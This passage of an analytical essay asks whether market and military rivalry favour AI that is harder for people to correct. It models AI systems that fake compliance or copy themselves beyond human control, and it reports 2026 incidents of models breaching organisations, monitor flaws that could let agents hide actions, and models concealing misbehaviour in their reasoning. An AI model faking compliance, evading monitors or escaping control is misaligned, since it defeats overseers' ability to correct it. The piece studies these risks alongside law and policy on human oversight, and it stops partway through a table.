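In the example, real compliance reduces a system's growth by 10%, pretending to comply by 15%, and copying itself outside human control by 20%. Evaluators misjudge both compliant and openly self-directed systems 10% of the time, and they never detect pretence. The table gives each type's growth as a share of what it would be without penalties or these reductions.

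| Penalty | Openly self-directed | Really compliant | Pretends to comply | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Real compliance does best only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A lighter penalty is too small to deter self-direction. A heavier one also hurts compliant systems, because evaluators sometimes punish them by mistake, so pretending to comply becomes the better strategy.

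The range of penalties that favours real compliance depends on how often evaluators are wrong. If they were wrong 5% of the time, the formulas would put no upper limit on the penalty, so even a complete ban would favour real compliance. If they were wrong 30% of the time, no penalty would. Better tests, or anything that makes pretence more expensive, may therefore do more good than harsher punishment.

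Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions, not forecasts, and they leave out the firms that decide which systems to train and sell. Still, a similar problem could arise inside a firm. Shelving is about the heaviest penalty a developer can impose on a model. If OpenAI trained a successor until it passed the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, the result might be a model that stays within its authority or one that has learned what the tests measure. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which developers penalised misbehaviour visible in models' reasoning, and strong training pressure led the models to hide it.

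### How large does the advantage have to be?

Even if less correctable AI has a competitive advantage, a small one may take a long time to matter. Suppose one firm has 90% of a market and a less careful rival has 10%. If the rival's sales grow by a fraction g relative to the leader's each quarter, the two are equal after

ln(9)/ln(1 + g) quarters.

| Rival's growth advantage per quarter | Time to reach parity |
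|---|---|
| 1% | 221 quarters (55 years) |
| 5% | 45 quarters (11 years) |
| 25% | 10 quarters (2.5 years) |

At 5%, governments and buyers would have years to respond, and the careful firm would have time to make its safeguards cheaper. At 25%, the rival could catch up before a new law took effect. Lo and Zhao derive a similar formula for the time a favoured type of AI needs to overtake another.

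The calculation requires a lasting advantage, and there seems to be no estimate of how much correctability slows a firm's growth. Anthropic reported that teams using auto mode shipped 25% more pull requests, but this is a single difference in output, not a difference in growth rate. If the rival's sales rose by 25% once and then grew at the same rate as the leader's, its share would go from 10% to about 12% and stay there.

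The slow figures are less reassuring because firms can copy each other. A leader that loses a few customers to a rival with fewer prompts can remove its own prompts in the next update rather than wait 11 years to react.

### What firms did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is very close to the race model, in which a firm's lead limits how safe it can be. The pledge was about whether the company would stop its own work, so dropping it is little evidence of whether Claude accepts shutdown, but it is good evidence that competition can weaken a promise to stop.

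Both leading firms nevertheless held back some of their work later in the year.

| Decision | What came before it | What the firm gave up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training (announced in August) | Its models' breach of Hugging Face | Two weeks of training on its latest models, and longer for its largest planned run |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments (August) | Claude models' breaches of three organisations during tests | Several weeks of that training |
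| OpenAI pauses training again (September) | A research model's unauthorised access to the internet | 11 days of training on its most capable models |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Failed internal tests | A release planned for October |
| Anthropic delays its next flagship model (November) | No incident, according to the company | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It also says monitoring takes about 20% as much computation as running the monitored models. If staff can't determine within 30 minutes whether a top-priority alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. These measures give people more power to stop AI during training, but they are a continuing burden that a less careful rival could avoid.

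OpenAI kept working on products for customers during its August pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), so customers may hardly have noticed it. Anthropic's pause, described in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, also affected training and testing, not the models already on sale.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a firm will give up something for correctability itself. The model fell short on two of the six behaviours that make up correctability: staying within granted access and keeping people informed. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was "a trade-off" for anything regarding safety and alignment. OpenAI acted before releasing the model, although the summer's incidents had already put the company under scrutiny. Nobody seems to have published an estimate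 of the revenue OpenAI lost by shelving the model, and it might have lost customers anyway if it had released a model that exceeds its authority.

### What has happened since October

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI's second pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. OpenAI had used teams of AI agents to attack its own defences and fixed the flaws they found. But on 22 October, the research groups METR and Redwood Research disclosed further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified this.

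On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next flagship model from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model gains its basic abilities. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if security hadn't improved enough by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company had already moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and related work.

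This is the clearest case of a firm slowing down without an immediate crisis, and it came nine months after Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause. But it followed a summer of incidents at Anthropic and its rivals. Smaller research also continued, and Amodei said it would make up for some of the lost time. The announcement couldn't put Anthropic's $81.3 billion share sale at risk, because the company had raised that money 11 days earlier.

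If the delay carried through fully to the model's release, it would use up about a third of the best closed models' lead over the best open ones, which Epoch AI estimated in May at four months. That would be a real loss, but a small one compared with the delay Amodei thinks would help. OpenAI's two pauses total less than four weeks, while Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches what he calls critical levels could reduce the risk substantially, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

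The 2026 evidence fits a weaker form of the race argument fairly well, but it doesn't support the strongest form, in which competition prevents any firm from slowing down. Firms accepted delays of days or weeks, usually after something had gone wrong, and mostly kept selling their existing products. Nobody has yet observed a leading developer give up its position to make its AI easier to correct.

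### Liability and reputation

The race argument is weaker if a careless firm pays for its own accidents. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which developers who ignore safety move faster but bear the resulting risk alone. Liability law could make real competition more like this model.

Suppose that skipping a safety check gives a firm an expected gain of 10 but creates a 5% chance of an accident that does 1,000 of damage. A firm that had to pay for all the damage would lose 50 on average, so it would do the check. But a firm with only 100 in assets can't pay more than that, so its expected loss is only 5 and it would profit by skipping the check. Liability is therefore better at preventing accidents that firms can pay for, such as a deleted database, than catastrophes.

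Reputation can spread good practice without legal penalties. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's account of this happening in hiring. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates give the reason they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also objects that Anthropic builds ever more powerful AI to set this example, which encourages others to race as well.

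Lo and Zhao describe another way AI systems could benefit from behaving well. Copies of the same AI can all fail at once, and people may prefer to restore the systems that have helped them, so helping works like insurance. With a 5% chance of such a failure in each generation and a 10% cost of helping, the fastest-growing type helps people half the time, even if people always know which systems to restore. The incentive weakens as AI systems become able to recover by themselves.

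Reputation also depends on outsiders finding out about failures. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), a former US official suggests judging AI companies as we judge airlines, by how long they have gone without a crash. But according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, Boeing hid the limitations of its 737 Max when it was under pressure to catch up with Airbus. An AI developer could similarly hide how often its model fails to stop when told to.

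### Does a shared disaster deter anyone?

A rival's accident could lead to public anger or new restrictions that hurt the whole industry, so every firm has some reason to care about its rivals' safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this incentive may not stop a race, however large the disaster.

Suppose two firms each plan to release a powerful model, and the first to do so gains 50. A hasty release carries a 10% chance of a disaster in which each firm loses 1,000. If both firms wait for better safeguards, the chance falls to 1%. When both make the same choice, each is equally likely to be first. The table shows one firm's average result.

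| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | +15 | −100 |
| Firm races | −50 | −75 |

If a firm's rival races, waiting doesn't prevent the disaster, so the firm might as well try to win. This holds even if the disaster would be ten times worse, because the firm faces the same risk whether it races or waits. But if the rival waits, the firm does better by waiting too.

In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each firm would do better by racing, whatever its rival did. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that firms are in a prisoner's dilemma and argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If the incentives resemble those in the table, each firm mainly needs to be confident that the others are waiting. If the winner's prize is large enough or waiting does little to reduce the risk, the firms do face a prisoner's dilemma.

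AI developers' requests fit the version in which trust matters. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement that every company faces pressure not to slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. In September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, which could help each firm check what the others are doing. Sam Altman agreed to do the same at OpenAI. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

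OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have discussed an industry standards body but haven't yet agreed on how much to slow down. Anthropic proposed a limited government waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety without breaking competition law. OpenAI's Chris Lehane thought the three companies could work together without one, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Even if they did, a rival that stayed out could keep racing. In his November essay, Amodei concluded that voluntary measures weren't enough and that only legislation could make every company comply.

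## Does rivalry between states favour less correctable AI?

A country's laws can bind all its AI companies but not a rival country's army. The argument that military rivalry weakens human control rests on the claims that a force that waits for a person to approve each attack may lose to one that doesn't, and that neither side can check whether the other is waiting.

Suppose two armies find each other's missile launchers at the same moment. One army's software fires after two seconds, while the other's requires approval from an officer, who needs a minute to answer. By then the launcher may be gone. Inspectors could count the launchers, but they would struggle to confirm that the software requires approval, because the owner could change that setting after they left.

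The Pentagon's targeting doctrine now includes a version of this argument. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision that discusses future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. According to the doctrine, the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine was describing the future and the official was describing the present.

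Rivalry doesn't put the same pressure on every kind of control.

| Kind of control | Example | Pressure to give it up | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | An officer approves each strike | Strong when seconds matter or the enemy jams communications | The officer may catch a mistake |
| Ability to abort | A pilot calls off a drone in flight | Weaker, but it needs a working link | It takes no time until someone uses it |
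| Political control over deployment | A government decides whether to send autonomous weapons to a border | Weak at first, but stronger once its forces depend on them | Leaders want to decide when a war starts |

### Why commanders want weapons they can call off

A weapon that nobody can stop also endangers its owner. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a conference that troops "have to be very careful" about how they use AI in lethal operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Soldiers make fatal mistakes too, as the title of *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) shows, though its author, Ramos, a former Army Ranger, argues for human judgment.

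Loss of control could also start a war that neither side chose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries guard a border with automated weapons, and each country's system has a 0.1% chance per day of mistaking something harmless for an attack and firing. The chance that at least one of them fires by mistake within a year is about 52%. Requiring approval from officers who catch nine in ten of these errors lowers that chance to 7% if both countries do it, and to 33% if only one does. A country can therefore benefit from requiring approval even if its rival doesn't, and without having to verify what its rival does.

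This depends on the officers paying attention. If they caught only 13.6% of errors, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the risk would still be about 47% with officers on both sides. A country that expects to lose a real battle by waiting may also accept a higher risk of an accidental one. The reply to the rivalry argument is therefore more convincing for aborting attacks and controlling deployment than for approving every shot.

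### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't specify what level is appropriate. An officer could exercise judgment by approving each target, or by deciding when and where to switch on a weapon that then finds its own targets.

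The directive therefore doesn't require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which discusses the 2012 version, notes that the phrase never appeared in it. The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must review such weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Some are exempt, including certain air-defence systems that a person supervises, and the Pentagon can waive the review for urgent military needs. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

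The rules require a weapon to break off an attack or get further instructions if it can't complete the attack within the time and area its operator intended. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching its functions off.

The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24. According to Breaking Defense (2023), it added ethical principles, a flowchart of the approval process and a working group to oversee it, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

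On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive again within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. In July, Just Security described the update as pending, and the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a new version since.

Trump's memo requires military AI to be "steerable, and controllable", but it also directs agencies to ensure by contract that no company can disable or materially change a system they rely on. So the government wants to keep the power to correct AI for itself and deny it to the seller, an issue that also arose in its dispute with Anthropic.

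The Pentagon is preparing to use many more of these weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth ordered staff to plan an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Two months later, the project's leaders set near-term deadlines for that work, Vincent reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

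The president could create the command himself but would have to notify Congress within 60 days, and the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander. These steps would give elected politicians some control over the organisation but wouldn't determine where it sends its weapons. If the armed forces come to depend on autonomous systems, a later president may find it hard to withdraw those systems, even with full legal authority.

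### How jamming removes the pilot in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, enemy jamming can take away a military's ability to abort an attack, even if no one on its side chose to give that ability up. Pilots on both sides steer small explosive drones by radio while watching video from an onboard camera. Jamming can drown out the radio signal, often near the target, where the pilot needs it most.

One solution is to let the drone finish the attack by itself. The pilot flies it towards the target and marks the target on the screen. Software on the drone then tracks the target in the video and steers towards it, even if the radio link fails. The pilot still chooses the target and when to attack, but can call off the attack only while the link works.

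Suppose, with invented numbers, that the radio link lasts to the end on 20 of 100 flights, and that on 5% of flights the pilot would see a reason to stop, such as a civilian approaching, in the last few seconds. With radio control alone, the pilot hits 19 targets and calls off one attack. If onboard guidance completes half of the other 80 attacks, it adds 40 hits, including two that the pilot would have called off. An army under attack would probably accept two such mistakes to triple its hits, though the people harmed would have no say.

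Under the American directive, this kind of drone would probably count as semi-autonomous, like a homing missile, because a person selected the target. It would therefore not need the senior review that most autonomous weapons do, even though its pilot might be unable to stop it.

But jamming doesn't always lead to more autonomy. Both sides also fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and the pilot's commands without radio. The pilot can abort until the last moment, but the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag. Armies have used these drones anyway, so rivalry can also reward a better way to keep a person in control.

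It is much harder to establish how often drones choose their own targets. Manufacturers and armies have reasons to exaggerate what their drones can do, and a video of a hit doesn't show whether a pilot or a program was steering. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have been used in some conflicts, though not widely, but their claim isn't independent confirmation. The case for last-stage guidance is fairly strong, because the reason is clear and the technology is simple, but it isn't good evidence that armies have generally stopped choosing targets themselves.

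### Why UN talks haven't produced a ban

Most countries say they want international limits on autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 states supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). When members of a UN weapons convention met in Geneva the following month, around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

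The convention needs agreement from all 128 members, so any one of them can block a decision. On 21 November, they agreed to spend two more years developing rules, without deciding whether those rules would be binding. Some observers suggest that supporters negotiate a treaty outside the convention instead. That would avoid the veto, but a treaty without the main military powers would do little to reassure countries that fear them.

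The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. China's stated position is much narrower. Its 2018 paper for the UN talks described the weapons of concern as having several features together, including no human control at any point in the task and no way to stop them once started. A weapon with a working abort command seems to fall outside that description, even if it chooses its own targets. So both the Chinese description and the American directive give more weight to stopping a weapon than to approving each attack.

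### Why nuclear restraint was easier to agree

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement did not provide for inspections, and nuclear launch software would be at least as hard for outsiders to inspect as the software in a drone.

Verification mattered less because neither country had much to gain by cheating. If some of a country's nuclear weapons can survive an attack, for example because they are on submarines, it can retaliate hours later. It can still do so if a person takes ten minutes to decide, while letting a program launch the weapons could start a war by mistake and get the country destroyed. Each government therefore has a good reason to keep a person in charge whatever the other does. A drone unit that waits for approval, however, may lose its target, so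 a promise to wait is harder to keep without proof that the enemy is waiting too.

The nuclear statement also leaves a gap because it covers the decision to use the weapons but not the information behind it. A president with a few minutes to respond to an AI system's warning would still have the authority to refuse to launch, but might have little basis for doing so.

### What the United States and China have agreed since

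In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but doesn't mention a rule about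 military operations.

Even as Bessent describes it, the agreement mainly protects political control over starting a major operation. It might still allow drones to select targets by themselves once a person had launched the operation. The leaders seem to have agreed to keep a power that neither wanted to lose, as with nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

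The incident channel could be useful without such a treaty, but the two governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident and who answers calls. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo adds that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents.

A call may also not be enough to prevent a crisis. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how either government could convince its rival that an AI agent inside the rival's infrastructure wasn't a deliberate attack. Shutting the agent down within minutes would be better evidence than a denial, but a government that couldn't stop it would have to ask its rival to wait while the damage continued.

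## Do legal duties of human oversight level the field?

A government can make every competitor in its market accept the same safeguard. A legal duty can therefore protect a careful firm from losing customers to a careless one, which voluntary pauses can't do. Whether the duty works depends on what triggers it.

Suppose a job costs 10 and a human check adds 1 (both numbers are invented). The table shows each firm's cost if the careful firm always checks and the others do only what is required.

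| What triggers the duty | Careful firm | Careless firm at home | Careless firm abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Doing the job in the country | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Selling to customers in the country | 11 | 11 | 11 |

A legal duty of human oversight removes the careful firm's disadvantage if it applies to every firm that sells to customers in a country, wherever the firm operates. If it covers only work done in that country, firms can move the work abroad. They can also relabel what they do, for example by calling an AI system's decision a recommendation if the law covers only decisions. Moving or relabelling an activity to escape a stricter rule is called regulatory arbitrage.

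### The Market Access Rule

American share trading shows what happens when a rule covers almost everyone. An order can reach an American stock exchange only through a registered broker. In the 2000s, some brokers let fast-trading customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identity, with no checks on the way, a practice traders called "naked access".

Skipping the broker's checks saved only microseconds, but that was enough to attract customers. Spicer's *"Naked access" now 38 pct of U.S. trading* reports an estimate by the consultancy Aite that naked access, in which orders skip these checks, grew from 9% of American share trading in 2005 to 38% in 2009. Filtered access, which is slower because the broker checks the orders, grew only slightly. JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs offered only filtered access, while some smaller brokers offered naked access. A New York Stock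 Exchange executive quoted in International Business Times' *Naked access trading practice breeds anxiety* said he understood the demand, because there was "a speed advantage", but thought naked access added risk to the whole system.

The SEC's reasons for stepping in resemble the race argument about AI. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) warned that brokers who had refused to offer naked access "could be compelled by competitive and economic pressures" to offer it. The agency also calculated that a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would send $720 million of orders in two minutes.

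The new rule, 15c3-5, requires brokers to apply the automatic order limits described earlier to every order before it reaches the exchange. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control the limits itself and can't rely on a customer's assurances. The rule also covers brokers' own trading, so a broker can't gain an advantage over its customers by exempting itself.

Some trading platforms that compete with the exchanges admit customers who aren't brokers, and the first draft of the rule wouldn't have required checks on those customers' orders. The final version requires the platform's operator to check them. Traders can't avoid the checks by moving abroad either, because an order for an American exchange still has to pass through a broker that the rule covers.

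The rule made careful and careless brokers more equal, but it was probably a bigger burden for small brokers than for large ones. The SEC estimated that compliance would cost an average broker about $83,000 at first and $82,000 a year after that. The yearly cost is about 8% of revenue for a broker that earns $1 million, and less than 0.01% for one that earns $1 billion. Some brokers thought the estimate was far too low, and one said building the systems would cost over $2 million a year. The SEC accepted that some small brokers might have to merge, but thought the protection was worth it.

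### What happened to the market

The SEC expected its rule to slow orders, make shares somewhat harder to trade and raise trading costs. Orders did slow down, but the other two predictions seem to have been wrong. *Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity*, a study of the final part of the rule, which took effect in November 2011, found that the checks drove out some strategies that depended on speed, but that shares became easier to trade and trading costs fell.

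This happened because some of the fastest traders had been profiting from other people's delays. Suppose a dealer offers to sell a share for $20.00, and news then raises its value to $20.05. If a fast trader buys before the dealer can update the price, the dealer loses five cents. If this happens in one sale in 10, the dealer must charge half a cent more on every sale to break even. If slower orders reduce it to one sale in 20, a quarter of a cent is enough. The study found that dealers passed all of this saving on to the people who traded with them.

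This suggests that safeguards don't always make an industry less efficient, but it may not apply to most AI work. In share trading, being first mattered more than being fast, so delaying everyone did little harm. A programmer who waits an hour for an agent to finish loses the hour even if every rival's agent is just as slow. A universal duty to ask permission would protect careful AI developers from careless competitors, but customers would still have to wait.

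### How firms still saved time

A year after brokers had to start complying, competition over speed was still weakening the checks. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) is based on interviews with more than 30 people from brokers, trading firms, exchanges and software suppliers. Most of the trading firms that built their own systems ran fewer checks on some strategies than on others to save time. Some brokers relied entirely on the exchanges' checks, which didn't catch every mistake. Others advertised how quickly they could check an order.

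Not all of this broke the SEC's rule, since the interviews included futures firms, which have a different regulator. The rule also requires only that controls be "reasonably designed", which leaves firms some choice. Still, firms seem to have moved from competing over whether to check orders to competing over how quickly they could check them.

Fines alone probably weren't large enough to prevent this. Bashur and Eckert (2021), in *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity*, put total fines over the rule's first ten years at about $80 million. Spread over the 1,375 brokers that the SEC expected the rule to cover, that is about $5,800 per broker per year, or 7% of the estimated yearly cost of complying. If regulators caught one violator in 20 each year, a broker that cared only about fines would comply only if the fine exceeded $1.6 million.

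Brokers have other reasons to comply, because a faulty program can ruin them, as one nearly ruined Knight Capital. This makes the rule easier to enforce than one that protects only other people. Even so, FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that supervises American brokers, lists firms that haven't set reasonable limits on orders.

### Europe's kill function

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) also requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, on every market they use. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". ESMA (2017), the EU's markets regulator, considers it essential, particularly when a program doesn't behave as expected. A firm must also know which program, and which trader or client, sent each order, so it can cancel one program's orders without cancelling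 the rest.

A kill function can't reverse completed trades, but it adds almost no delay to ordinary trades. The Chicago Fed listed a "kill switch" among the controls that might have limited Knight Capital's loss.

The regulation also requires firms to test whether their controls work. Every year, a firm must run its trading systems and controls, including the kill function, at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. It must then write a report, have the report checked by its internal auditors, if it has any, and fix whatever problems it finds. Its compliance staff must always be able to reach someone who can use the kill function.

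These tests are more demanding than a written promise to keep a stop button, but the firm designs them and assesses the results itself. It could choose an easy test, so the tests' value depends largely on whether the regulator examines the reports closely.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to sort job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the law's requirements for human oversight. The developer has to build the necessary controls into the system where this is technically possible, or specify what the organisation using it should do, or both. That organisation assigns people to oversee the system, and they must be able to:

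- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when something goes wrong
- interpret its output correctly
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency known as automation bias
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

The last requirement addresses the harm that stopping can do, for example when an agent is halfway through moving a live database. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that other articles add duties on matters such as risk management, record keeping and accuracy.

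Article 14 mostly requires the cheaper parts of correctability. People must be able to interrupt and overrule the system, but they generally don't have to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing, border control, migration and asylum, where a wrong match could deprive someone of their freedom.

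Article 14 gives its powers to the organisation using the system. It doesn't require the developer to keep its own off switch, and it doesn't let a rejected job applicant stop the system that rejected them. It could therefore help a company control its own AI while doing much less for strangers the company has no reason to protect.

### Why the duties were postponed

None of this is binding yet. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. In July 2026, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

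One competitiveness argument for delay is that companies need technical standards before they can comply efficiently. Article 14 asks for oversight that is "appropriate and proportionate", and a developer that guesses what this means may have to rebuild its product later. The American experience supports this concern. Bashur and Eckert complain that brokers had to piece together the Market Access Rule's requirements from informal guidance, much of which emerged through enforcement.

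Another common argument is that European companies would spend money on compliance that foreign rivals could spend on better products. This is less convincing for sales within Europe, because the AI Act also covers foreign developers that sell there. It is more convincing for a European company that uses a high-risk system at home and competes for customers abroad, since its foreign rivals may have no such duty.

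Delay also penalises companies that prepared early. If compliance costs €600,000 a year (an invented figure), a developer that was ready in August 2026 will have spent €800,000 by December 2027, an expense a slower rival could avoid. Companies that remember this may put off preparing for the new dates in the hope of another postponement.

### California's limits on firing by AI

California's law applies to a narrower set of decisions. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It will bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision, using the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews.

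National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that an employer can't use output that the reviewer finds misleading or can't corroborate. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the result.

This duty seems to cost too little to make many employers move. Suppose a warehouse company considers firing 200 people a year on the advice of software, and each review takes an hour of a manager's time at $60. The reviews cost $12,000 a year, far less than moving a warehouse would. Local competitors have the same duty, so an employer that already reviewed such decisions carefully should lose nothing.

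Relabelling is the greater risk, because the law doesn't define "primarily". An employer could describe the software's score as one factor among several and skip the formal review. The law also covers less than a bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, which would have applied to hiring, promotions and job assignments, and to independent contractors as well as employees. So an employer might still be able to let software decide who gets the worst assignments, or rely more on contractors. Courts will probably have to settle some of these questions.

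### Do companies move, relabel or comply everywhere?

Neither Article 14 nor the California law applies yet, so a company that says it will leave because of them is making a threat or a prediction. It might hold back a product in anticipation, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether it did so because of these laws or for other reasons, such as privacy law or weak demand.

Brokers and traders warned the SEC that the Market Access Rule would drive out small firms and make shares harder to trade. Some strategies did disappear after the rule took effect, but trading became easier overall. The clearest evidence of firms shifting the work is that some brokers left the checks to the exchanges, which didn't require anyone to move abroad.

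But companies sometimes apply one region's rules everywhere. Legal scholars call this the "Brussels effect" when the rules come from the EU. A company has a reason to do this when keeping two versions of a product costs more than applying the stricter rule to all its customers.

This suggests that some parts of Article 14 will spread more easily than others. A developer that has built a stop button for European customers can include it elsewhere at almost no extra cost, and removing it might take more work. Monitoring the system adds a staff cost at every site, so a company has much less reason to do it where the law doesn't require it.

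A rule can also affect customers it wasn't meant to cover, as when Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for everyone to comply with an order about foreign nationals. That was an emergency order, not a duty of oversight, but a company that can't tell which customers an oversight rule covers might likewise apply it to all of them.

European rules don't always spread, however. According to Spicer, naked access grew to 38% of American trading while Europe didn't allow it. Brokers could easily treat the two markets differently because the exchanges were separate. American practice changed only when the American regulator acted.

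### Does the law buy oversight or a signature?

When a law requires a person to approve a decision, that person may simply sign without reviewing it. If a manager has 50 firing recommendations to review in a morning, the easiest way to comply is to sign them all. The employer can then truthfully show that a person took part in every decision, even though the software made the decisions. This may be worse than having no reviewer, because the worker and the courts may assume that somebody considered the case.

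The evidence on approval fatigue makes this objection hard to dismiss, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that Article 14 doesn't adequately address the causes of over-reliance. The law concentrates on the developer, but a reviewer's trust in the system also depends on its design and on their working conditions. The paper also considers how hard it is to enforce a duty to make people aware of their own bias. A company can show that its staff attended training, but not that they remembered it while working.

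California's law is somewhat stronger than a rule requiring only human approval, because the reviewer has to find supporting evidence. The worker can also ask for a description of the data about them that the system used, which may reveal a mistake. But the employer only has to state in its notice that a person corroborated the result, and a hurried reviewer could cite the same faulty data the software relied on.

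The Market Access Rule also requires the broker's chief executive to certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the firm has reviewed them. Critics said a chief executive was unlikely to be a specialist in such controls. The SEC had allowed for this, and expected chief executives to do five of the 35 hours of initial compliance work, with specialists doing the rest. Certifying the controls gives the chief executive a reason to ask questions, but it isn't evidence that they will stop a faulty program.

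A law can instead require a company to show that intervention works.

| Rule | What the company must do | What could make it a formality |
|---|---|---|
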